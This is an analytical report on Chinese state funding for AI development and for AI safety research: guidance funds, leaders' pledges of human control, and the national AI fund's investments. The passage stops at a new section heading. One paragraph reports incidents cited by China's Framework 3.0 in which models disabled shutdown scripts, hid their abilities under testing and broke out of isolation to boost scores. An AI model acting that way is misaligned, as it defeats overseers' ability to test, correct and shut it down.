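# Chinese state funding for AI capability and for AI safety research

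## How the Chinese state pays for AI, and what counts as safety research

The Chinese state pays for artificial intelligence through research grants, subsidies, the budgets of public laboratories, cheap loans and many investment funds. Central ministries control some of this money, and provinces, cities, state banks and state-owned companies control the rest. Most of it goes into building AI or getting people to use it, but the state also backs a smaller set of bodies that study its risks. One is the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), a network of institutions. Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025) expect its progress to shape how people in China and abroad discuss the risks of the most advanced AI.

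China has no official total for its spending on either AI capability or AI safety research. According to *China's Techno-Industrial Strategy in the Xi Era* (DiPippo, Sine and Lenain, 2026), it does not publish detailed budget breakdowns by economic function or disclose the value of its subsidies to the World Trade Organization. Outsiders have to make their own estimates, which can differ greatly. *Chinese Public AI R&D Spending* (Acharya and Arnold, 2019) put public investment in AI research and development in 2018 at a few billion dollars, with low to moderate confidence. For the same year, the Science and Technology Policy Institute, an American research centre, found only $138 million that was potentially comparable with the official US figure for non-defence AI research. The institute was much stricter about what it counted, checking where the money came from, who finally received it,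 in which years, and how much of it went to non-AI or non-research spending.

### Who controls the money

Basic research depends mainly on central bodies. According to Luong (2024), *Testimony before the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission*, the two largest funders are the Chinese Academy of Sciences, which runs research institutes, and the National Natural Science Foundation of China, which awards grants. Luong puts their 2023 funding at ¥170 billion and ¥42.8 billion respectively (at about ¥7 to the dollar), but those sums cover all the sciences. In December 2023 the foundation announced plans for just six basic research projects on generative AI. The science and finance ministries set the rules for a third source of grants, the National Key R&D Programs. Since 2018, a separate national "megaproject" has also paid universities, companies and laboratories to work on AI.

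Some laboratories also get a steady budget instead of competing for each project. The State Key Laboratories received $925 million in 2019 from the education ministry, the science ministry and the Academy. By Luong's count, companies such as iFlytek and Huawei managed nearly 40 percent of the 469 known State Key Laboratories in 2022.

Subsidies come from both central and local government. In 2021 the finance ministry and the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology promised ¥10 billion over five years to "Little Giants", smaller firms in sectors that Beijing considers strategic. Cash subsidies have become scarcer as local budgets tighten, and tax relief has grown in their place. Since 2023 all qualifying firms have been able to deduct 200 percent of their research costs from taxable income. The state forgoes this tax revenue, but the published totals don't separate AI research from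 research on batteries or drugs.

The state also uses guidance funds, state-backed funds that buy shares in companies to steer investment towards policy goals. In January 2025, the General Office of the State Council (2025), the office of China's cabinet, issued rules on who can approve them. The State Council approves national funds that use central money, provincial and prefecture-level governments approve their own, and counties need permission from a higher level of government. Public institutions, which include most universities and research institutes, may not start new funds with budget money or their own revenue.

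A government sponsor commonly aims to supply 20 to 30 percent of a fund's target, according to *Chinese Government Guidance Funds*, a study from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). The rest is "social capital", which means any money from outside the government budget. It includes contributions from state-owned companies and state banks, so it often isn't private. The 2025 rules forbid local governments to force these companies and banks to contribute, which suggests that some had tried to.

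State banks also lend directly, often below market rates. The central bank can steer this lending by refinancing the types of loan it favours, as it did in 2024 with a ¥500 billion facility for technology and equipment. A cheap loan is worth only the interest it saves the borrower, and that saving does not appear in any budget.

"State money" has two defensible meanings. The narrow one is money from government budgets. The wide one also includes money from state banks and state-owned companies, because the state controls them. The wide meaning gives far larger totals, so a comparison is misleading if it uses one meaning for AI development and the other for safety.

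### From the announcement to the spending

Fund sizes cause most of the confusion in press reports, because the same fund has several sizes at once. Take an invented city that sets up an AI fund. Two years later its accounts might look like this:

| Stage | Amount | What has happened |
|---|---|---|
| Announced | ¥10 billion | The mayor has named a target at a press conference |
| Committed | ¥6 billion | Partners have signed pledges: ¥2 billion from the city budget, ¥3 billion from a city-owned company and a state bank, ¥1 billion from private investors |
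| Paid in | ¥3 billion | Each partner has transferred half of its pledge |
| Invested | ¥2 billion | The fund has bought shares in AI companies |
| Spent | ¥1 billion | Those companies have paid for chips, staff and electricity |

The headline was ¥10 billion. The city treasury has so far parted with ¥1 billion.

Chinese government guidance funds often raise much less than their targets. CSET counted 1,741 of these funds in early 2020, which had raised ¥4.76 trillion of a combined ¥11 trillion target. Wei, Ang and Jia's *Promise and Pitfalls of Government Guidance Funds in China* reports that only 26 percent of the 1,849 funds in its data had reached their target size by 2021, and about a third had made any investment. News reports described the national venture capital guidance fund that opened in December 2025 as a ¥1 trillion fund. The government capital in it is ¥100 billion, according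 to Yicai's *China Launches CNY1 Trillion Venture Capital Guidance Fund to Back Hard Technology*, and the founders hope to attract the other ¥900 billion.

Specialists' totals for government guidance funds differ widely and need checking. DiPippo and colleagues put commitments to all guidance funds at more than ¥13 trillion by 2025, with about half invested. Wang, in *Why China’s AI Bubble Is Also Industrial Policy*, gives ¥7.7 trillion committed at the end of 2024. One year of growth can't plausibly explain the difference. My best guess is that the two totals measure different stages of funding, and that the larger one is closer to a sum of targets. Targets can be much higher than commitments. After Wang excludes funds for public-private infrastructure projects, the remaining 2,023 funds have commitments of ¥6.44 trillion against a target of ¥10.39 trillion.

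Some announced sums are forecasts of total investment rather than state funds or budgets. In June 2026 Bloomberg reported a five-year, ¥2 trillion Chinese plan for data centres. Trivium China (2026), a research firm, traced the number to a January 2025 press conference, where officials had projected the total public and private investment that a national build-out of data infrastructure would bring about.

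Funding totals can also count the same money more than once. National funds seldom buy shares in companies directly. The 2025 venture fund, as Wang describes it, puts money into regional funds, which put money into smaller funds that private managers usually run. If ¥1 billion passes through all three levels, adding up the capital at each level gives ¥3 billion. Money that one fund has invested in another has not yet reached a company. Tracing investments to the companies that receive them avoids this problem. Stanford SCCEI's *Government Venture Capital and AI Development in China* summarises a study that did so. Its economists estimated that government venture funds invested $912 billion over a decade, and they followed the money through four layers until they could trace more than 90 percent of the investments to specific firms.

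Buying shares also differs from giving a grant. A ministry that grants a start-up ¥100 million expects no repayment or return. If a fund buys ¥100 million of the start-up's shares, the state owns an asset that may triple in value or become worthless. The start-up often carries much of that risk. Wang reports that more than 80 percent of Chinese venture and private-equity deals oblige the company to buy the shares back, with interest, if it misses a goal such as a stock-market listing. DiPippo and colleagues call such deals disguised loans. Guangzhou's new AI fund has a minimum annual return of 4 percent, according to Yicai's *Guangzhou Forms USD2.9 billion Fund*, and the city will supply no more than 35 percent of the capital.

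Adding the state's share purchases to its subsidies overstates how much it gives away. It also skews any comparison with safety research, because a team studying how to keep an AI system under human control usually has no shares to sell and so can't get money through the largest funding channel. Comparing safety grants with capability grants is fairer than comparing them with all state funding for capability.

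### Building AI, spreading it, and what companies pay themselves

Capability funding is state money that helps build more capable AI models, or the chips and data centres they need. A grant to design a new training method is one example. Adoption funding helps firms and public services use existing AI, for example by subsidising a hospital that installs a diagnostic program. The distinction matters because adoption funding can be very large and have little to do with AI. Beijing set aside ¥250 billion in 2026 for its trade-in scheme, which gives consumers a discount when they replace old goods and now covers smartphones, tablets and AI-enabled products. If that sum were counted as capability funding, it would be far larger than any other item on the list.

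Some funding is hard to classify. For example, several local governments issue compute vouchers, which cover part of a firm's bill for rented computing power. A start-up can use one to train a model and a retailer can use one to run a customer-service chatbot, so whether a voucher funds AI development or AI use depends on who redeems it.

Company spending is separate from state funding. The technology company Tencent invested ¥53 billion in the second quarter of 2026, according to BOFIT's *Weekly Review 34/2026* (2026), from the Bank of Finland's institute for emerging economies. That is nearly as much as the ¥60 billion national AI fund the state set up in 2025. Tencent's investment is relevant to the size of China's AI effort as a whole, but only the public contribution to such projects, such as a tax break or a fund's purchase of shares, counts as state funding. State-owned companies are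 harder to classify because they invest their own revenue under political direction. Their spending is state money in the wide sense but not the narrow one.

### What *anquan* covers

The Chinese word *anquan* (安全) means both "safety" and "security", and policy documents rarely specify which is meant. Translators render it differently. *AI Safety/Security Governance Research Report (CAICT 2025)*, the ChinAI newsletter's translation of a Chinese think-tank report, uses both words. China's main national standard for generative AI has "security" in its own English title, while CSET's translation of the title uses "safety".

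That standard, the Standardization Administration of China's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2025), is a good guide to what officials ordinarily mean by "safety". Its appendix lists 31 risks. The first eight concern content that violates "socialist core values", from incitement to subvert state power to pornography. The next nine are kinds of discrimination, followed by commercial violations such as disclosing someone else's trade secrets, and then breaches of other people's rights, including privacy. Only the last two concern ordinary reliability, meaning answers that are badly wrong or useless in high-stakes settings such as medicine and finance. Developers must write at least 50 test questions for each of the first 17 risks and 20 for each of the others. The list includes neither help with building weapons nor loss of control, a situation in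 which people can no longer direct, correct or shut down an AI system.

The AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0, which bodies under China's internet regulator released in September 2025, covers both, putting political content, weapons misuse and loss of control under one *anquan* heading. It suggests "circuit breakers" for extreme situations and calls for humans to keep the final decision. In *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, Sheehan and Singer (2025) read this as evidence that Beijing may be taking more seriously safety talk that had been mostly symbolic.

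Alex Colville of the China Media Project, a group that studies Chinese political language, had warned against this kind of reading two months earlier. Ten of the 17 companies that signed a Chinese AI safety pledge in December 2024 also had input into the new standards, so the pledge probably used "safety" in the standards' sense, which puts political security first. A body involved in drafting the standards helped write a set of sample test questions in which Taiwan's democratisation counts as "undermining national unity".

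The two positions are closer than they look. Framework 2.0 is non-binding guidance, and Sheehan and Singer themselves write that control of political content has been the main driver of China's binding AI rules. Later evidence about practice tends to support Colville. Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (2026), written after the World AI Conference in Shanghai, found that regulators were still concerned mainly with information security and content, and that leading laboratories treated safety more as a compliance duty than as a research priority. A budget line for "AI *anquan*" should therefore be counted as frontier AI safety research, which aims to prevent severe harm from the most advanced general-purpose models, only if evidence beyond the label supports it.

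Technique alone can't determine whether work counts as safety research. Framework 2.0 recommends removing sensitive material on nuclear, biological and chemical weapons from training data. The national standard requires developers to filter out illegal political content. An engineer could use much the same software for both jobs, which differ only in the harm they are meant to prevent.

Suppose a ministry gives a university ¥10 million for "large-model *anquan* evaluation", and the team writes 5,000 test questions. 3,000 check for banned political content and leaks of personal data, 1,000 check for wrong medical answers, and 1,000 check whether the model would help someone make a pathogen or resist being switched off. Under the broadest meaning of *anquan*, the whole ¥10 million is safety funding. Excluding content and data security reduces the total to ¥4 million, and counting only frontier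 safety reduces it to ¥2 million. Both smaller figures assume that every question costs the same, which is doubtful because testing for pathogen knowledge needs biologists. If the public record shows only the project's title, a researcher who wants a single figure has to count either nothing or the full ¥10 million, so it is better to report both as a range.

### The order of work

Because there are no official totals, the analysis has to proceed in steps. It starts with what Chinese leaders have said about keeping AI under human control, because that determines which research they would have to fund to keep their word. Keeping chatbots politically reliable would require a different budget from preventing loss of control. The next step is to count capability funding and safety funding separately, stating which years each figure covers and what stage the money had reached between announcement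 and spending. Only figures of the same kind can then be used to calculate the safety share, which is safety funding divided by safety and capability funding combined. Interpretation comes last, because a small share could mean that officials are indifferent to safety, or that safety research is cheap compared with chips and data centres.

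## What Chinese leaders have said about controlling AI, and what it would cost to act on it

Since 2024, Chinese leaders have repeatedly said that people must stay in control of AI. Li Qiang, the premier and second-ranking official, called human control a red line at the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2024, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China*. Concordia AI, a Beijing organisation that follows Chinese AI policy closely, also promotes safety work and has written a risk framework with the state-backed Shanghai AI Lab, so it has some reason to look for signs of progress.

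A government can announce a red line without spending anything, but acting on it could mean paying for research, model testing, regulators' salaries or an emergency system. A firm commitment would also include a sum, a share of spending, a responsible agency or a deadline. A resolution of the Communist Party's Central Committee or a five-year plan rarely contains a budget, but it influences what every ministry spends. A speech abroad or a technical guide has much less influence.

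### From the Third Plenum to the Shanghai action plan

In July 2024 the Central Committee held its Third Plenum, a meeting about economic and institutional reform. Its resolution has a short clause telling the state to "establish an AI safety supervision system" (建立人工智能安全监管制度). Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19* (2025) points out that the resolution also linked AI safety with national security. A supervision system needs staff, but the clause doesn't include a sum or name an agency. The resolution's 2029 deadline for all its reforms does apply. Because *anquan* is a broad term, a system that only checked chatbots for banned political content could arguably satisfy the clause.

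In Davos in January 2025, Ding Xuexiang called unrestrained competition in AI a "gray rhino", meaning a likely danger that people neglect, and said China "will not engage in reckless international competition". Ding was executive vice-premier, one of the seven members of the Politburo Standing Committee, and head of the Party's science and technology commission. He compared safety to a car's brakes, without which nobody can accelerate with confidence. Concordia AI takes the "gray rhino" label seriously because officials seldom use it, and its earlier uses in finance accompanied government action. However, China could keep Ding's promise of restraint without spending money on safety.

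Xi Jinping's remarks in 2025 were more practical. On 28 February the Politburo, the Party's top 24 officials, held a study session on building a safer China. Xi presented AI safety as part of national security, and participants grouped AI risks with natural disasters, unsafe food and cyberattacks, favouring "preemptive prevention" for all of them. Three days earlier, the government had released a new National Emergency Response Plan that lists AI safety among the risks to monitor, alongside animal epidemics and financial anomalies.

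The Politburo held another session in April, this time on AI itself. Xi's remarks there closely resembled a phrase in the later 15th Five-Year Plan, "safety monitoring, risk early warning, and emergency response". Carrying this out would require people and equipment to detect and respond to an AI emergency. Xi may have been more specific in private. Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies notes in DigiChina's *Forum*, a collection of specialists' comments, that outsiders see only summaries of these sessions. Xi's address to Asia-Pacific leaders that autumn was vaguer. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #23* quotes him as wanting AI to develop in a "beneficial, safe, and fair direction".

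The most direct call for research money came on 26 July 2025, when the World AI Conference in Shanghai released a Global AI Governance Action Plan. Its 13 proposals included shared platforms for safety testing, plans for emergency response, and more investment in research on safety, transparency and interpretability (understanding how a model arrives at its answers). Concordia AI's *Special Edition* (2025) calls the plan's practical impact uncertain because the conference, not the central government, issued it, and no government body has publicly taken responsibility for it. The proposals are for international collaboration and do not specify whether China or other countries would pay.

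### A state think tank's ranking of loss of control

In November 2025 the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT) published a 58-page report on AI safety that ranked loss of control as a "medium-low priority". CAICT, a think tank under the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, advises on policy and tests models, so its priorities could affect what the ministry does.

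Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24* reports that CAICT ranked harms by severity, likelihood and the maturity of the relevant technology. Severe and likely harms that already occur in current systems rank highest. Data leaks from chatbots in certain industries rank in the middle because they are likely and the technology is widely used, but the harm is less severe. CAICT judged that loss of control would be very severe but is unlikely in the near term, and that the relevant technology is immature. It still recommended long-term monitoring and technical preparation.

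This is a reasonable way to assign inspectors, who should spend their time on existing problems, but a poor way to assign research money. Learning to control a much more capable system could take years, and waiting until the danger is likely might leave too little time. CAICT's advice to prepare technically suggests it partly agrees. Its report isn't government policy, but the same reasoning could plausibly lead a ministry to spend money on data leaks first.

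### From the five-year plan to the Shenzhen talks

In March 2026 the government published the 15th Five-Year Plan, which covers 2026 to 2030. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in the 15th Five-Year Plan* (2026) counts 30 mentions of AI in the plan and finds much more on safety than in the previous one. The new plan calls for risk management over the whole life of an AI system, stronger registration of algorithms and more security assessments, and it repeats Xi's language on monitoring and emergency response. These tasks would need regulators, testers and an emergency system. The previous plan had only a brief line on "accelerating AI safety technology innovation", which was closer to a promise of research than the new tasks are.

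In its annual report, presented at the same time, the National Development and Reform Commission, China's planning agency, called for "accelerating the construction of an AI safety risk prevention and control framework". A year earlier, it had written only of "integrating safety and ethics into AI R&D and applications". The new wording describes something the state could build, but does not specify its size. Li Lecheng, the industry minister, said at a press conference that AI must "remain under the control of people". In the same weeks, Miao Wei, a former industry minister, called for a mechanism to manage AI emergencies across several departments, with regular drills, which suggests he thought the existing arrangements were inadequate.

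Xi mentioned loss of control in January 2026, at a Politburo session on future technologies in general. His first known mention specific to AI came on 17 July, in a speech at the World AI Conference (Xi, 2026, *Keynote speech by Chinese President Xi Jinping at opening ceremony*). He called for laws, technological monitoring, early warning and emergency response to "ensure that AI is always under human control", and ended with a call to "constantly refine measures to forestall loss of control".

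Specialists disagree about how much this changed. Xiaomeng Lu of the consultancy Eurasia Group sees a subtle but meaningful shift, because leaders used to leave safety to the end of their remarks or mention it in passing. In the same DigiChina collection, Arcesati is more cautious, because "control" in Chinese AI policy can also mean political control, cybersecurity or a preference for domestic technology. Arcesati doesn't find it clear that leaders are worried about alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend. But Xi distinguished "inherent" risks from "secondary" ones, which may point to concern about flaws in the models themselves. Arcesati also asks whether the speech will lead to more technical safety research or only to tighter regulation, which is the important question for budgets. Kendra Schaefer of Trivium China expects more testing before release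 and stricter rules on what companies can publish.

Two months later, TC260, the national committee for cybersecurity standards, released the most detailed official text on the subject, *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), written under the guidance of China's internet regulator. Its preface warns that AI has begun to improve itself recursively and that humans might lose the ability to predict and control its speed and direction. Zheng Nanning, the scientist who briefed the Politburo in April 2025, had given a similar warning in Shanghai that July.

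The framework also describes reported incidents in which models refused to shut down and altered or disabled the shutdown script. In other reports, models hid their abilities when they detected a test, or broke out of isolation and entered real outside systems to raise their test scores. CAICT had ranked loss of control low partly because it thought the danger unlikely in the near term, so by its own method, incidents like these are a reason to rank the risk higher.

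TC260 repeats Xi's phrase about keeping AI "always under human control" and proposes work on shared norms for catastrophic risks, but it is a standards committee and can't set the national budget. The law scholar Wen Yuheng explained in a state television interview (华侨网, *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！*, 2026) that version 3.0 is guidance, though regulators can still measure companies against it. Singer and colleagues thought version 2.0 might foreshadow technical standards and possibly regulations. If version 3.0 does the same, companies may pay for much of the work.

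On 9 October 2026 the Central Committee and the State Council jointly issued guidelines on "new quality productive forces", the leadership's term for growth driven by advanced technology. Few Chinese policy documents have more authority. The text (Xinhua, *中共中央 国务院关于发展新质生产力的意见*, 2026) has one sentence specifically on AI safety, which calls for systems of technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response to make AI "safe, reliable and controllable". A later item calls for stronger governance of AI and biology together. Neither passage specifies a funding amount, a responsible agency or a date.

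Xi met Donald Trump in Shenzhen in November. According to China's account of the talks, the two countries should keep AI "always under human control", as Catherine Thorbecke reported in *The AI arms race has a new front* (December 2026). Trump said "joint guardrails" were needed but gave no details.

### What each statement would require the state to pay for

The activities in the table follow from the wording of each statement. In most cases nobody has promised to fund them.

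| Date | Speaker or document | Wording or request | What it would require | Sum, share, agency or deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2024 | Third Plenum resolution | "AI safety supervision system" | Regulatory staff | General 2029 deadline for reforms |
| January 2025 | Ding Xuexiang, executive vice-premier | No "reckless international competition" | Nothing | None |
| February and April 2025 | Xi Jinping, Politburo sessions | Prevention, monitoring, early warning, emergency response | Monitoring and an emergency system | None in the published accounts |
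| July 2025 | Global AI Governance Action Plan | More investment in safety research | Research, testing, emergency planning | No sum or implementing agency |
| March 2026 | 15th Five-Year Plan | "safety monitoring, risk early warning, and emergency response" | Staff, assessments, an emergency system | Covers 2026–2030; no known safety sum |
| March 2026 | Planning commission's report | "AI safety risk prevention and control framework" | Probably staff and monitoring | Annual report; no known safety sum |
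| July 2026 | Xi Jinping, World AI Conference | "always under human control" | Lawmaking, monitoring, an emergency system | None for safety |
| September 2026 | AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0 | Prevent loss of control | Technical safeguards, largely at companies | Non-binding; can't allocate public money |
| October 2026 | Central Committee and State Council guidelines | "safe, reliable and controllable" | Monitoring and an emergency system | None in the AI passages |
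| November 2026 | China's account of the Trump–Xi talks | "always under human control" | Nothing specific | None known |

Chinese leaders have repeatedly called for monitoring and emergency response, but the only explicit request for more safety research funding is in the 2025 action plan, which came from a conference and has no known agency responsible for it. A ministry could therefore follow the leadership's most common instruction by setting up an incident centre, without funding any research on how to keep advanced AI under control.

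The lack of spending figures is weak evidence that the state doesn't intend to spend, because Chinese plans often set a direction and leave ministries to find the money, and five-year plans do influence budgets. Comparing how the same documents treat AI development is more useful.

### More detail and better funding tools for development

The 15th Five-Year Plan covers AI development in much more detail than AI risks. Its technical priorities include high-performance chips, more efficient ways to train and run models, AI agents and swarm intelligence. It also proposes "exploring pathways towards AGI development", although the Chinese term for artificial general intelligence (AGI) can also mean general-purpose AI. Much of the rest follows the AI+ initiative, the national programme for spreading AI through the economy. Concordia AI found that the only concrete examples of risks in the plan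 were "data abuse, deepfakes, and privacy breaches", which do not include loss of control.

Officials also have a figure to measure AI development against, but no similar figure for safety. The head of the planning commission cited a projection that AI-related industries will produce more than ¥10 trillion a year by 2030. This is a forecast of output, not of state spending.

The item on AI in the October 2026 guidelines has four sentences. The first three cover products such as AI phones and humanoid robots, the supply of computing power and data, and the use of AI across industry. The last, about a sixth of the item's text, covers safety. Elsewhere, the guidelines promise small technology companies a larger tax deduction for research and call for a way to keep investment growing in "future industries", including embodied AI (AI in robots and other physical machines). The passage on future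 industries may not bring any new public funds, because it tells officials to make full use of existing fiscal policies and attract outside capital. Still, the guidelines give officials specific tools for development, which the sentence on AI safety doesn't do.

The planning commission's March 2025 report was similarly unbalanced. It included the phrase about "integrating safety and ethics", but it also included a new venture fund for emerging technologies, including AI. This appears to be the national venture capital fund that opened in December 2025. Concordia AI thought the fund could include some safety investments but would probably focus on development.

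Xi's 2026 speech gives safety a more equal share of the space. One of its four main points is about risk, and Xi returned to safety twice more. But he gave figures and a deadline only for foreign aid. China promised developing countries 5,000 training and seminar places over five years, and 30 countries access to an AI weather-warning system.

Framework 3.0 is the exception, because nearly all of the 48 pages of its Chinese text are about risks and how to handle them. But TC260 calls promoting AI innovation and development the "first priority" (第一要务) in the same sentence that gives development and safety equal weight. The document that is most precise about loss of control has no authority over budgets, and the documents with the most budget authority are vague about the subject.

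### The cost of acting on the promises

The cost depends on what "always under human control" means. If it means being able to detect and respond to an incident, the state needs a monitoring centre, a testing team and a chain of command for emergencies. A centre that employed 300 staff at ¥1 million each a year, including overheads, and spent ¥200 million a year on computing would cost ¥500 million a year. These figures are illustrative assumptions and don't come from any Chinese plan.

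Monitoring alone can't guarantee control, because somebody must still be able to correct the system or shut it down, and the framework's examples include models that interfered with their shutdown. Researchers don't yet know how to guarantee control over AI that is much more capable than people. Keeping the promise literally would therefore require research, though nobody can say how much. On similar assumptions, a programme with 1,000 researchers would cost ¥1 billion a year for staff and perhaps another ¥1 billion for computing.

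Together, the centre and the research programme would cost ¥12.5 billion over the five years of the current plan, about a fifth of the ¥60 billion national AI fund. Research spending and share purchases aren't directly comparable, but the comparison gives a sense of scale. China could afford the work even if the true cost were twice as high, so a lack of money would be a poor explanation for leaving research out.

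Companies would bear some of the cost, so it would not appear in the state budget. The voluntary pledge that Chinese AI companies signed in December 2024 includes putting resources into dedicated safety teams, which the companies would pay for themselves. If regulators later require more testing, company spending on safety could grow a lot while public funding stays the same.

The most forceful way to keep control of AI might need very little public money. Zhou Hui, a legal scholar at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, has proposed a law that would let the State Council suspend the development or deployment of specific high-risk AI. The State Council would need expert advice on when to use that power, but most of the cost would be lost business for the companies it stopped. Officials who want AI to drive growth might find those losses harder to accept than a research budget of a few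 billion yuan.

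## The national AI fund and other state investment in AI companies

The National AI Industry Investment Fund is the central government's dedicated fund for buying shares in AI companies. It opened in Shanghai in January 2025 with ¥60.06 billion (about $8.2 billion). The industry and finance ministries set it up to speed up investment in AI infrastructure and cutting-edge technology, as Ma and Tan reported in *China sets up 60b yuan national AI fund to accelerate tech innovation* (2025). Public records and news reports from its first 21 months show only about ¥5.4 billion of investments. The state appears to have pledged the rest but not yet invested it.

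### How the money reaches a company

The fund is a limited partnership, in which one partner runs the business and the others only supply capital. Global Times' *China sets up 60 billion yuan investment fund to accelerate AI innovations* (2025) names two partners, the third phase of the China Integrated Circuit Industry Investment Fund and Guozhi Investment. The first is the national chip fund, better known as the "Big Fund". Guozhi is a state-backed Shanghai company that also manages the AI fund, according to Cao's *New AI fund in China to pour US$8 billion into early-stage projects*. *China's National AI Fund Signals Strategic Shift from Chip Support* (zhangxinyue, 2025) puts the chip fund's share at ¥60 billion, which leaves about ¥60 million, or 0.1 percent, for Guozhi.

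China set up its third chip fund in May 2024 with ¥344 billion, slightly more than the first two funds combined. The first raised ¥138.7 billion in 2014 and the second raised ¥204.1 billion in 2019, according to *China is ‘doubling down’ on local chip development* (Lim, 2024). The finance ministry holds the largest stake in the third fund, and the other backers include state banks and investment firms linked to local governments.

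State money therefore passes through two funds before it reaches a start-up. The finance ministry or a state bank pays it into the chip fund, which passes it to the AI fund. Guozhi then uses it to buy shares in the start-up. If the company later lists on a stock exchange or buys its shares back, the money and any profit return by the same route.

The ¥60.06 billion is what the partners have pledged. zhangxinyue writes that the chip fund "injected" its part in full, but there are no public accounts to confirm this. No one has published how much of the ¥60 billion came from the finance ministry and how much from the banks. All of it is state money in the broad sense, but the share that came from the government budget is unknown.

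The fund has a term of 13 years. Zhang Jianhua, an industry ministry official, said it would "invest early, invest small" and support computing power, algorithms, data and applications, singling out embodied AI. The fund's largest known deals fit this approach poorly. DeepSeek, which develops large language models, was worth more than ¥330 billion when the fund invested, and the speech-recognition company iFlytek has been publicly traded since 2008.

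### The investments found so far

The fund has never published a list of its investments. On 19 October 2026 Wei Wei, who heads the industry ministry's science and technology department, told a press conference that it had invested in a number of high-quality projects, but gave no names or sums. The fullest list is unofficial and comes from 新浪网's *中网投、中移动链长基金、国智投的 AI 项目投资统计* (2026), an article on the Chinese portal Sina that combined company registrations with news reports and found about 16 deals. Commercial databases can miss most of these. Fundable, for example, lists only the fund's investment in the robot maker Deep Robotics.

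The best-documented deal is with Kling, the video-generation business of the short-video company Kuaishou. The AI fund agreed to pay ¥1.4 billion for about 1.14 percent of Kling, according to TechNode's *Kuaishou’s Kling AI brings in China AI fund with RMB1.4 billion investment* (2026), which draws on a Kuaishou stock-exchange filing. According to the same filing, Charoen Pokphand Robot agreed to pay ¥131.45 million for about 0.11 percent. Both investors received redemption rights, which are buy-back terms common in Chinese venture deals.

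The AI fund supplied ¥1 billion of the more than ¥50 billion that DeepSeek raised in its first outside funding round in mid-2026, according to unnamed sources in EMSNow's *DeepSeek Completes First Funding Round, Raises Over CNY 50 Billion*. Registry data reported in 东方财富网's *DeepSeek首轮融资落地 腾讯、宁德时代、国家人工智能产业基金悉数入股* (2026) support this figure. They put the fund's stake at about 0.28 percent, which would be worth a little over ¥0.9 billion at a valuation of ¥330 billion.

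DeepSeek gave the national AI fund better terms than it gave other investors. The fund bought its shares directly, kept its voting rights and can sell at any time. The other investors, including Tencent and the battery maker CATL, had to join a partnership managed by DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, and can't sell for five years. The fund holds 0.28 percent of DeepSeek, about a tenth of Tencent's indirect stake. That gives it almost no voting power, so any influence it has over DeepSeek probably comes from its state ownership.

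The AI fund led a round for Moonshot AI, which makes the Kimi models, that raised more than $3.5 billion (roughly ¥23 billion), according to 新浪网. The fund's share of the round is not public. Counting the whole round as the fund's money would add more than four times the fund's total known investments. Cheng (2026) reported in May that other state investors had also become Moonshot shareholders, including Beijing's AI fund, a fund under the state-owned Shanghai Guosheng Group, and the state telecoms company China Mobile. Nobody has published what any of them paid.

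Most of the smaller deals appear only in the company registry, which records registered capital but not the price of the shares. In July 2026 the chip designer Aijie Kexin added the AI fund as a shareholder and raised its registered capital from about ¥5.28 million to ¥5.41 million, National Business Daily reported. The fund almost certainly paid far more than the ¥130,000 difference, because its DeepSeek stake cost about ¥1 billion and corresponds to only about ¥46,000 of registered capital.

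A November 2026 notice on Sina (新浪网) adds one more company, Shenzhen's Shiyuan Technology. The table below lists the deals with at least some public detail. Sina is also the source for the stakes in iFlytek, Deep Robotics and the cybersecurity company Chaitin.

| Company | Main business | AI fund's own part | Co-investors or whole round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kling | Video generation | ¥1.4 billion for about 1.14% (agreed August 2026) | Charoen Pokphand Robot: ¥131.45 million |
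| DeepSeek | Language models | About ¥1 billion for about 0.28% (registered July 2026) | Whole round: more than ¥50 billion |
| Moonshot AI | Language models | Sum not public; led the round | Whole round: more than $3.5 billion |
| iFlytek | Speech and language models | 0.80%; sum not public | Other shareholders in a listed company |
| Deep Robotics | Robots | 3.81%; sum not public | Not known |
| Chaitin | Cybersecurity | 8.95%; sum not public | Not known |
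| Aijie Kexin | Chip design | Probably about 2.4%; sum not public (July 2026) | No other new shareholder reported |
| Shiyuan Technology | Not stated in the notice | Sum not public (November 2026) | A Changzhou venture fund and others |

Kling and DeepSeek account for about ¥2.4 billion of the ¥5.4 billion in known investments. The true total is probably higher, perhaps much higher, because the lead investor usually supplies a substantial part of a round as large as Moonshot's $3.5 billion. If the AI fund put up a tenth of that round, its share would be about ¥2.3 billion.

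### Safety in the mandate and the portfolio

None of the public descriptions of the fund's purpose mentions safety. Zhang's list covers computing power, algorithms, data, applications and embodied AI. The fund's registered business scope is private equity investment and asset management. The partnership agreement isn't public, so the managers may have more freedom than these descriptions suggest. A company that sold tools for testing models could arguably qualify under "algorithms" or "applications".

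Chaitin is the only known investment with a safety label, but the label 新浪网 gives it, "AI *anquan*", can mean either "AI safety" or "AI security". "Security" is the better translation because Chaitin is known for software that protects websites from attack. Good cybersecurity makes it harder to steal a powerful model or misuse the systems it runs on, but it isn't research on preventing loss of control, so Chaitin doesn't belong in a count of frontier AI safety funding.

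No company known to be in the portfolio works mainly on frontier AI safety. The model developers may spend some of the fund's money on testing their own models, but no breakdown has been published. Their main aim is capability. Liang told investors in at least one meeting that DeepSeek would keep pursuing artificial general intelligence, according to Fortune (2026), and the company's managers said research would come before short-term profit.

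The internet regulator and the finance ministry set up an older state fund, the China Internet Investment Fund, in 2017. Its chair, Wu Hai, lists "AI *anquan*" alongside robots and self-driving cars as an area for investment. 新浪网 found at least 36 AI companies among the fund's 100 investments: 13 in chips, nine in robotics, six in large models, six in applications and data, and two in quantum technology. That breakdown has no category for safety. The same internet regulator guided TC260 in writing its detailed framework on loss of control.

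These portfolios are weak evidence of how much officials worry about AI safety, because safety researchers seldom work in organizations that sell shares. They are better evidence of where the money goes. The AI fund has made no publicly known contribution to frontier AI safety research, apart from whatever its companies choose to do themselves.

### Local funds and state-owned companies

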